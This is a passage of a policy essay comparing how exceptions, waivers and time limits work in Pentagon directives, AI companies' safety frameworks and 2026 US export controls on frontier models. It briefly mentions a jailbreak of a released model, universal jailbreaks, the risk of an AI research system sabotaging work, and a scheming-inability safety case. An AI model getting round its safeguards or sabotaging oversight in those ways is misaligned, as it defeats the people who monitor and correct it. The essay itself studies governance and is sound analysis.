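The directive is also due to change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked whether the schedule left enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised version by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a 2023 law requires the secretary to inform the defense committees of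 any change within 30 days, but not the public.

Section 1061 also covers waivers under any successor to the directive, so a revision would not automatically end the notices. But if the revision exempted more weapons from the senior review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers, and Congress would receive fewer notices even though officials were reviewing fewer weapons.

Congress could prevent this by writing parts of the directive into law. According to Basumallik and colleagues, both chambers were working in July on autonomous weapons provisions for the next defense act. The Senate's draft set out detailed rules but did not directly address the waiver, so it was unclear whether the waiver power would survive. The analysis suggests that detailed rules should expire after one or two years, because the technology could soon make them obsolete.

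### The three clauses compared

| Question | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | DHS Directive 139-08 | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies a waiver? | A written finding that a safeguard would raise overall risk or block critical operations | Documented technical and operational reasons | Urgent military need |
| Who approves it? | The agency's chief AI officer, who may not delegate | The department's chief AI officer | The deputy secretary of defense, at another senior official's request |
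| How long does it last? | No final end date | No expiry date, according to Bowman | No limit |
| How does it continue? | The same officer certifies it every year | No renewal procedure reported | No renewal procedure |
| Who hears about it? | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary | Relevant officials inside the department | Congressional defense committees within 30 days, under Section 1061 |
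| Is there a rule on precedent? | None | None reported | None by name, but a waiver doesn't cover later versions |

The Pentagon's clause has the fewest written conditions, although it covers the most dangerous systems. But its approver is the most independent, because the deputy secretary decides at someone else's request, while the other two clauses leave the decision to an official whose job includes promoting AI. Only the OMB clause requires anyone to review a waiver after it is granted. A yearly certification by the deputy secretary, with a copy to the defense committees, would combine an independent approver with repeated review.

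### Time-limited approval as a way to move faster

The ambulance director used a time limit to restrain an exception, but an organization can also use time limits to approve things sooner. The Pentagon did this in a memorandum on drone defenses that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. Unauthorized drones had been flying over American bases and other sensitive sites, and commanders were waiting months for permission to use equipment that could stop the drones. The memorandum shows what happens to both safeguards when the main aim is speed, though it isn't specifically about AI.

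According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the memorandum, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Troops can then use the equipment while officials finish the longer-term paperwork. The memorandum makes early approval the normal response to good test results, whereas Article 46 of the EU's AI Act allows something similar only for exceptional reasons.

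The memorandum also makes refusals harder. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the applicant must notify Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction."

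The ambulance service's director had to write a nine-part record to say yes, whereas here an official has to write an explanation to say no. Barkett and colleagues describe this shift in the burden of proof as gradual and unnoticed within an organization, but Hegseth ordered it openly. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

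The case for the change is reasonable. A slow approval can get people killed, just as a long wait on hold can, and officials who are blamed only for accidents have little reason to hurry. The faster approvals also depend on test results, which the ambulance director did not yet have. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which uses the Pentagon's other official name, adds that the memorandum leaves the equipment's operating rules unchanged. The memorandum also doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

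Lawyers generally have 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. A corrected version of the memorandum, dated November 5, changed who handles these reviews. The first version had a deputy general counsel coordinate legal support and help with a review before fielding. According to Vincent, the new version removes that role and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. The task force exists to get drone defenses into use, so its lawyer may find it harder to delay one.

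The published accounts don't mention a maximum length for a time-limited approval, a test for renewing it, or what happens if the paperwork is unfinished when the approval ends. By then the equipment may be guarding a base. Officials would still have to make a second decision at expiry, but the rules would favor renewal, because an official who let the approval lapse would probably have to justify that as a denial and record the risk of inaction, while one who renewed it would not.

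The memorandum also turns approvals into precedents. If another part of the military or another federal agency has already cleared a component or a use, officials must rely on that work to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same equipment for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This sensibly avoids duplicated work if the first review was thorough, but the accounts don't exclude interim approvals from the rule. One base could receive a 90-day approval based on early tests, and a second base could cite it in the third week, before the paperwork for the first approval was complete.

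## Exceptions in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies write their own safety rules, so they can change a rule they find too strict and have less need for waivers than a government agency does. Anthropic and OpenAI still allow themselves to go ahead with a model partly because a competitor is taking greater risks, and Anthropic also allows itself to depart temporarily from its safeguards. None of these exceptions has a set expiry date. In its two most disputed decisions, in May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic changed its rules instead of granting itself an exception.

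### What a framework promises

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The company usually promises that if a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

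Many of the promises are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company may be more or less careful in practice. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can decide against one without making an exception.

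### Temporary departures at Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the safeguards on its models and explaining whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must then keep to those safeguards or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations," generally in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This doesn't apply to temporary changes, and the policy doesn't define "temporary."

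Anthropic can therefore depart from a safeguard without setting an end date, and the policy has no separate procedure for approving the departure beforehand. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a departure that began the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. The ambulance director, by contrast, filled in the record before switching the system on.

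The policy does require Anthropic to discuss in each report how any noteworthy departure, even a temporary one, affected the overall risk. The report must also cover whether decisions to use powerful models inside the company between reports still look reasonable given new information. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report, and at least 200 employees see it without redactions. They can object, but possibly only after the departure has ended.

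### When a competitor takes more risk

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An internal safety advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

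Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. OpenAI's conditions limit this danger, but its safeguards could still fall to just above those of the least careful company. The conditions don't include an end date or require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the competitor withdraws its model or makes it safer, although either change would be a natural point for the exception to expire.

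Anthropic's version concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add to what other companies' models already pose. For example, if a competitor had released a model that could help terrorists design a new pathogen, Anthropic might argue that a second such model would add little danger. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the board's members, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

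This approval has no expiry date either, but Anthropic must reassess the same models in its next Risk Report, at most six months later. That works somewhat like a renewal, except that a late or unconvincing report would not automatically take a model out of use.

One of Anthropic's restraints has an end point. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company must then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A pause could therefore end because a competitor caught up, even if the safeguards weren't ready.

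Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which says that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Internal councils approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Google aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The framework sets no time limit on departures from the protocols.

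| Decision | Who approves it? | When does it end? | Who hears about it? | Is there a rule on later cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic departs temporarily from a safeguard | No separate approval procedure | No fixed limit | Readers of the next Risk Report | None |
| Anthropic goes ahead because of marginal risk | The board and the Trust | No fixed limit, but the next report must assess the models again | The public, with redactions | None |
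| OpenAI adjusts to a competitor | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | No fixed limit | The public | None reported |
| Anthropic amends its policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | When the board amends it again | The public, by the day it takes effect | The new rule covers them |

### A test without approval and a missed deadline

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from the safety board the two companies had set up to review such deployments. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft at first denied the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. Because nobody had granted an exception, the board had no stated reason, scope or end date to examine.

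Anthropic's first recorded departures from its policy were much smaller, and the company disclosed them itself. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a sensible reason for a longer interval, but the amendment gave every later round three extra months when a one-time exception of three days would have covered the delay.

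The same review found that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin the old policy required. The new policy replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because Anthropic had concluded nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. By Barkett and colleagues' criterion, this change looks like learning because it followed new information about what the tests could do.

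### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard, which was meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Before the change, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," such as a skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

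Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Its change log gives two reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For AI systems that do AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

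The first argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could publish the weights, and Anthropic could not recall them. The log also doesn't record whether the company's defenses would have met the older wording. If they would have, the company had no urgent reason to change it a week before a major release. Otherwise, the amendment took the place of an exception.

If its defenses fell short, Anthropic could also have used a provision in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards the company could not put in place immediately. Anthropic promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until those safeguards were ready. That arrangement would have ended once theship safeguards were in place, whereas the amendment left no required safeguards to complete.

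The policy has since come to cover insiders again, but only at a higher level of capability. Anthropic now recommends that companies with models that can automate AI research protect those models against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

### Dropping the promise to pause

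Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In the new version, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry needed, and stopped promising to pause unilaterally if it could not provide the industry-wide measures.

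Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. It conceded that the situation it feared had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

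The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break its promise. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements among AI companies and governments harder. In a second post, he describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments," because Anthropic can change it at any time. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that from the start.

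Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to promise a pause under all circumstances, but a weaker reason to remove the promise before the feared situation had arisen. The company could have kept the rule and added an exception for that situation, which would end once the relevant competitors had adopted strong safeguards. But a promise the company already expected to break would have misled anyone who relied on it. Anthropic pointed to competition, which counts against the change by Barkett and colleagues' test, though the company may still be right that a lone pause could make the world less safe.

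The dispute continued into the autumn. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitments among reasons to doubt the company, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of what Anthropic is willing to do, but they don't oblige it to do the same next time.

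### Changing a rule instead of granting an exception

An amendment replaces the old rule, so there is no temporary permission to review when it expires. Supporters of the old rule have to persuade the company to restore it, whereas the ambulance service's rule applies again after 90 days. A non-precedent label would also be pointless, since the new rule is meant to govern later cases.

Amendments have advantages over exceptions. Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Its *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the policy changes since the previous report. Outsiders can therefore criticize an amendment, whereas they might never hear about a private exception. The new rule also applies to every later model, so the company can't present it as special treatment for one product. But frequent changes make the policy harder to follow. Anthropic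 has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

An amendment can also work like a reclassification. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of a model that can automate AI research, which determines when some of its strictest obligations apply. Under the revised definition, a large speedup from AI tools does not by itself cross the threshold if other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is a coherent aim. But a model that produces this kind of speedup could avoid mandatory external review without a waiver.

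The law gives companies another reason to amend a framework before departing from it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines may not apply to the best-known promises, because Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal obligations, which applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

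OpenAI handled a difficult case differently in 2026, applying its existing threshold without first raising it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, announced that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework and had put its largest planned run of one type of training on hold. Two weeks after the August announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the existing threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December.

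### Anthropic's restraints of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several restraints in an essay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

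The company will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more powerful models. *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* (the-geek.ru) describes this rule as experimental and says safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, along with independent safety audits, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026).

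A time limit on a restraint has the opposite effect of a time limit on an exception. After Anthropic's 14 days, researchers may use the model unless someone acts to stop them. The delay to pretraining is more cautious because it depends on progress on security and alignment as well as on a date, though Anthropic itself judges that progress.

Calling the wait an experiment makes it easier to introduce and easier to drop. Press accounts of the essay don't mention how Anthropic will decide whether the experiment has worked. France's camera experiment also lacked a standard for success, which helped supporters obtain extensions. In Anthropic's case, the same gap could help anyone who wants to end the wait.

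### Exceptions that don't count as evidence

In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a procedure for approving AI systems, called Risk-Based Evaluability Design, which would add the missing expiry dates. Under this procedure, every approval needs a named approver, a date and an expiry, and "an expired authorization is no authorization." Anyone who grants an exception to the procedure's rules must also record a reason, an approver and an expiry for the exception.

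R-BED also separates permission from evidence. Each safety claim about a system has a status, such as supported, refuted or unresolved, and an exception doesn't change that status. On March 1 the ambulance service would have to record as unresolved the claim that its system rarely misses a cardiac arrest. The director's approval wouldn't change that entry, and neither would 90 days of use unless the service had collected evidence that met the procedure's standard. This would make it harder for people to treat the approval as a sign that the system was safe.

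The service would also have to choose the highest acceptable error rate before looking at the results. By the same calculation as for the shuttle's 24 safe flights, 299 cases without an error would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, but showing that it is below 0.1 percent would require 2,995. The 300 cardiac arrests in the invented case would be just enough for the first standard but far too few for the second.

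Evidence can expire as well. R-BED ties each result to the version of the system that produced it, and an approval can't outlast the fixed expiry date of any evidence it depends on. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a small patch requires a person to check that the evidence still holds. Srivastava acknowledges that the procedure doesn't account for many small patches adding up to a large change, and recommends that organizations set a limit on them.

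Nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The procedure would do little to stop a company from removing a requirement, as Anthropic did with its protection against insiders.

### How long does a safety case last?

Google already uses a kind of time-limited finding. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the company's published summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous level of capability, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach that level either. The reviewers' concern about how long the scheming safety case would stay valid applies to such findings too, because Google might substantially improve the relevant abilities between tests. Some of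 these abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful.

An expiry date on a safety case matters only if permission to use the model depends on the case. The reviewers could not tell whether Google used this one in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or wrote it only as research. OpenAI links reviews to permission more clearly. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Those reviews depend on events rather than dates, so a model that has been on the market for a year would need a separate deadline for another review.

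Frequent renewal would take a lot of reviewers' time. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing Google's safety case, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Renewing a case every three months with the same scrutiny would require the equivalent of more than one full-time reviewer.

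## The US restrictions on frontier models in 2026

Before June 2026, American AI companies did not need the federal government's permission to release a model. That month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither restriction had an end date when it began, but both were over by July 8. The exceptional act in these cases was a restriction, so if such restrictions became normal, companies would need permission for every new frontier model. Critics believe this has already happened. The White House says that cooperation is voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models.

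### An order that disclaimed licensing

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how President Trump called off the signing of an AI order in May, about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that "voluntary" review of new models could become a de facto licensing system. The draft already contained a clause saying it did not authorize licensing, but this evidently hadn't reassured Sacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the risk was worth taking. They argued that without an agreed process, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

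On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model." Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. A developer that took part could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and would choose those partners with officials.

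The disclaimer in section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore could not cite section 3 as its authority for making developers apply for permission. But the clause did not cover agencies' existing powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserved. Section 5 also gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not have sued the government for ignoring the disclaimer. Like a court's non-precedent label, the clause limited how people could use one text but did not stop them from reaching the same result on another basis.

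The clause also didn't address precedent, so officials could still treat one developer's consent to a review as a reason to expect consent from the next.

### "Until further notice"

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Mythos 5 was for selected partners, while Fable 5 was a version for general use with safeguards against hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a license before giving any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because the company could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, it disabled both models for everyone.

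The requirement applied "until further notice," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The restriction would have continued until somebody ended it, as would an open-ended approval of the ambulance service's system.

Lutnick cited laws but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5. The reported source was Amazon, an Anthropic investor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained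 that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view.

Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases. If Lutnick had stated his standard, outsiders could have judged whether other companies' models met it. He might have had good reason to keep the jailbreak secret for a while, but he could have disclosed the standard without revealing the jailbreak.

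### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS had sent similar letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

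Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the letter's two legal grounds. A 2018 law authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license when an export might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, was unprecedented.

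It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule could plausibly apply to a foreign employee with access to a model's weights. But a customer only sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology.

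Commerce could reply that a foreign competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough, because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce, since an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. He calls the legal authority plausible but criticizes the letter for having no standards.

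In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests House members thought BIS didn't yet have that power. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and a restriction that short can easily end before a court rules on it.

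Imposing the controls also took fewer approvals than an exemption from them normally would. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licenses, so they would have had to review one from Anthropic even if it sought to restore access for only a single customer.

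### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the controls. His second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees and the organizations listed in its annex use Mythos 5 without a license, but Fable 5 remained restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Listed organizations therefore couldn't be sure how long their permission would last, and the reported terms didn't explain how others could join the list.

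The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer." No published order required this. OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases." The company therefore expected the restriction on GPT-5.6 to end, but some form of government involvement in later releases to continue.

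Lutnick lifted all the controls on Anthropic on June 30, after 18 days. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter cites Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, examined the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong."

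Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter defined neither condition and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic could sell both models again, but Commerce could withdraw them as quickly as before. On July 8 the administration also cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

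| Step | End date | Reasons given | Provision for later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2: executive order | None for the review framework | General aims of security and innovation | Section 3 authorizes no mandatory licensing |
| June 12: controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Until further notice" | None beyond the laws cited | None reported |
| June 26: exemption for listed organizations | None reported | Appropriate safeguards, without details | Lutnick may change the scope and the list |
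| June 26: preview of GPT-5.6 | "Short-term," with no date | A government request over security concerns | OpenAI expects a "repeatable process" |
| June 30: end of the controls | None, but Commerce may reimpose them | Anthropic's progress and commitments | Anthropic will cooperate on future releases |
| August: review framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |

None of these steps had a fixed expiry date or a non-precedent label. The restrictions still ended within weeks, probably because both sides had strong reasons to settle. Anthropic's customers were losing access to its best products, and Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A small company might have had less influence over how long a similar restriction lasted.

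### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials discussed it with large technology companies on August 4. Some details emerged afterward, including an exemption for lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

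By September a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. A developer that can't read the rules can't prepare for a review, or tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed basic points that outsiders could not settle, such as which models the framework covers. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

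A published hacking benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for, so there is some reason for secrecy. But the June order classified only the benchmark. The government could publish the deadlines, the procedure for choosing trusted partners and any expiry date without revealing any test questions.

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico's reporting in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." Less than four months after the order, then, an official was treating US testing before foreign sharing as the normal procedure. The request concerned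 sharing with a foreign government, so it isn't evidence that the companies needed permission to release the models.

A company may limit a release without the government asking it to. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages that month, starting with approved business users. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* attributes the delay to the company's own safeguards for a model with critical hacking abilities, and mentions no government request. Counting every staged release as evidence of licensing would overstate the government's role.

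### Voluntary or licensed?

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the one on open questions, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one. In his view, the administration sets standards for models, decides who gets early access and clears the public release, and companies agree because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank, but people outside the left are also worried. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing partners could let it punish companies it was in conflict with. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies whenever someone finds a vulnerability.

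These fears have a basis in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. But without a published standard, people can't tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

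The White House can cite the text of its order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The administration can also argue that the export controls were a separate response to a specific danger. It lifted them once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, and does not appear to have imposed similar controls on another developer since.

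The two sides mostly disagree about what would happen to a company that refused voluntary review. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of a company that stayed outside the June order's process, and that the industry now knew this. His answer weakens the claim that the two policies are separate, because he is in charge of export controls and presented them as the alternative to voluntary review.

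The White House is right that the arrangement is formally voluntary, because no published rule makes it illegal to release a frontier model without the government's approval. But the critics better describe how a company would weigh its options. No major developer seems to have openly refused a review since June, and until one does, nobody can be sure how the government would respond. Under a formal licensing system, developers would at least know what standard they must meet, how long a decision will take and where they can appeal. The present arrangement may give the government much of a licensing agency's influence without obliging it to provide a standard, a deadline or an appeals process.

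### Self-policing and existing powers

In the fall the administration put more emphasis on voluntary commitments. At the White House on September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called this approach "self-policing," according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump described it as "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

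On December 3 officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are the first firm public deadlines since August. The government has set no date by which it must publish the framework or give up the option of reimposing controls.

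As in June, the government has compulsory powers alongside the voluntary arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and a new White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Even if nobody can enforce a commitment directly, it may be useful evidence against a company that breaks it.

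### Proposals for a temporary power

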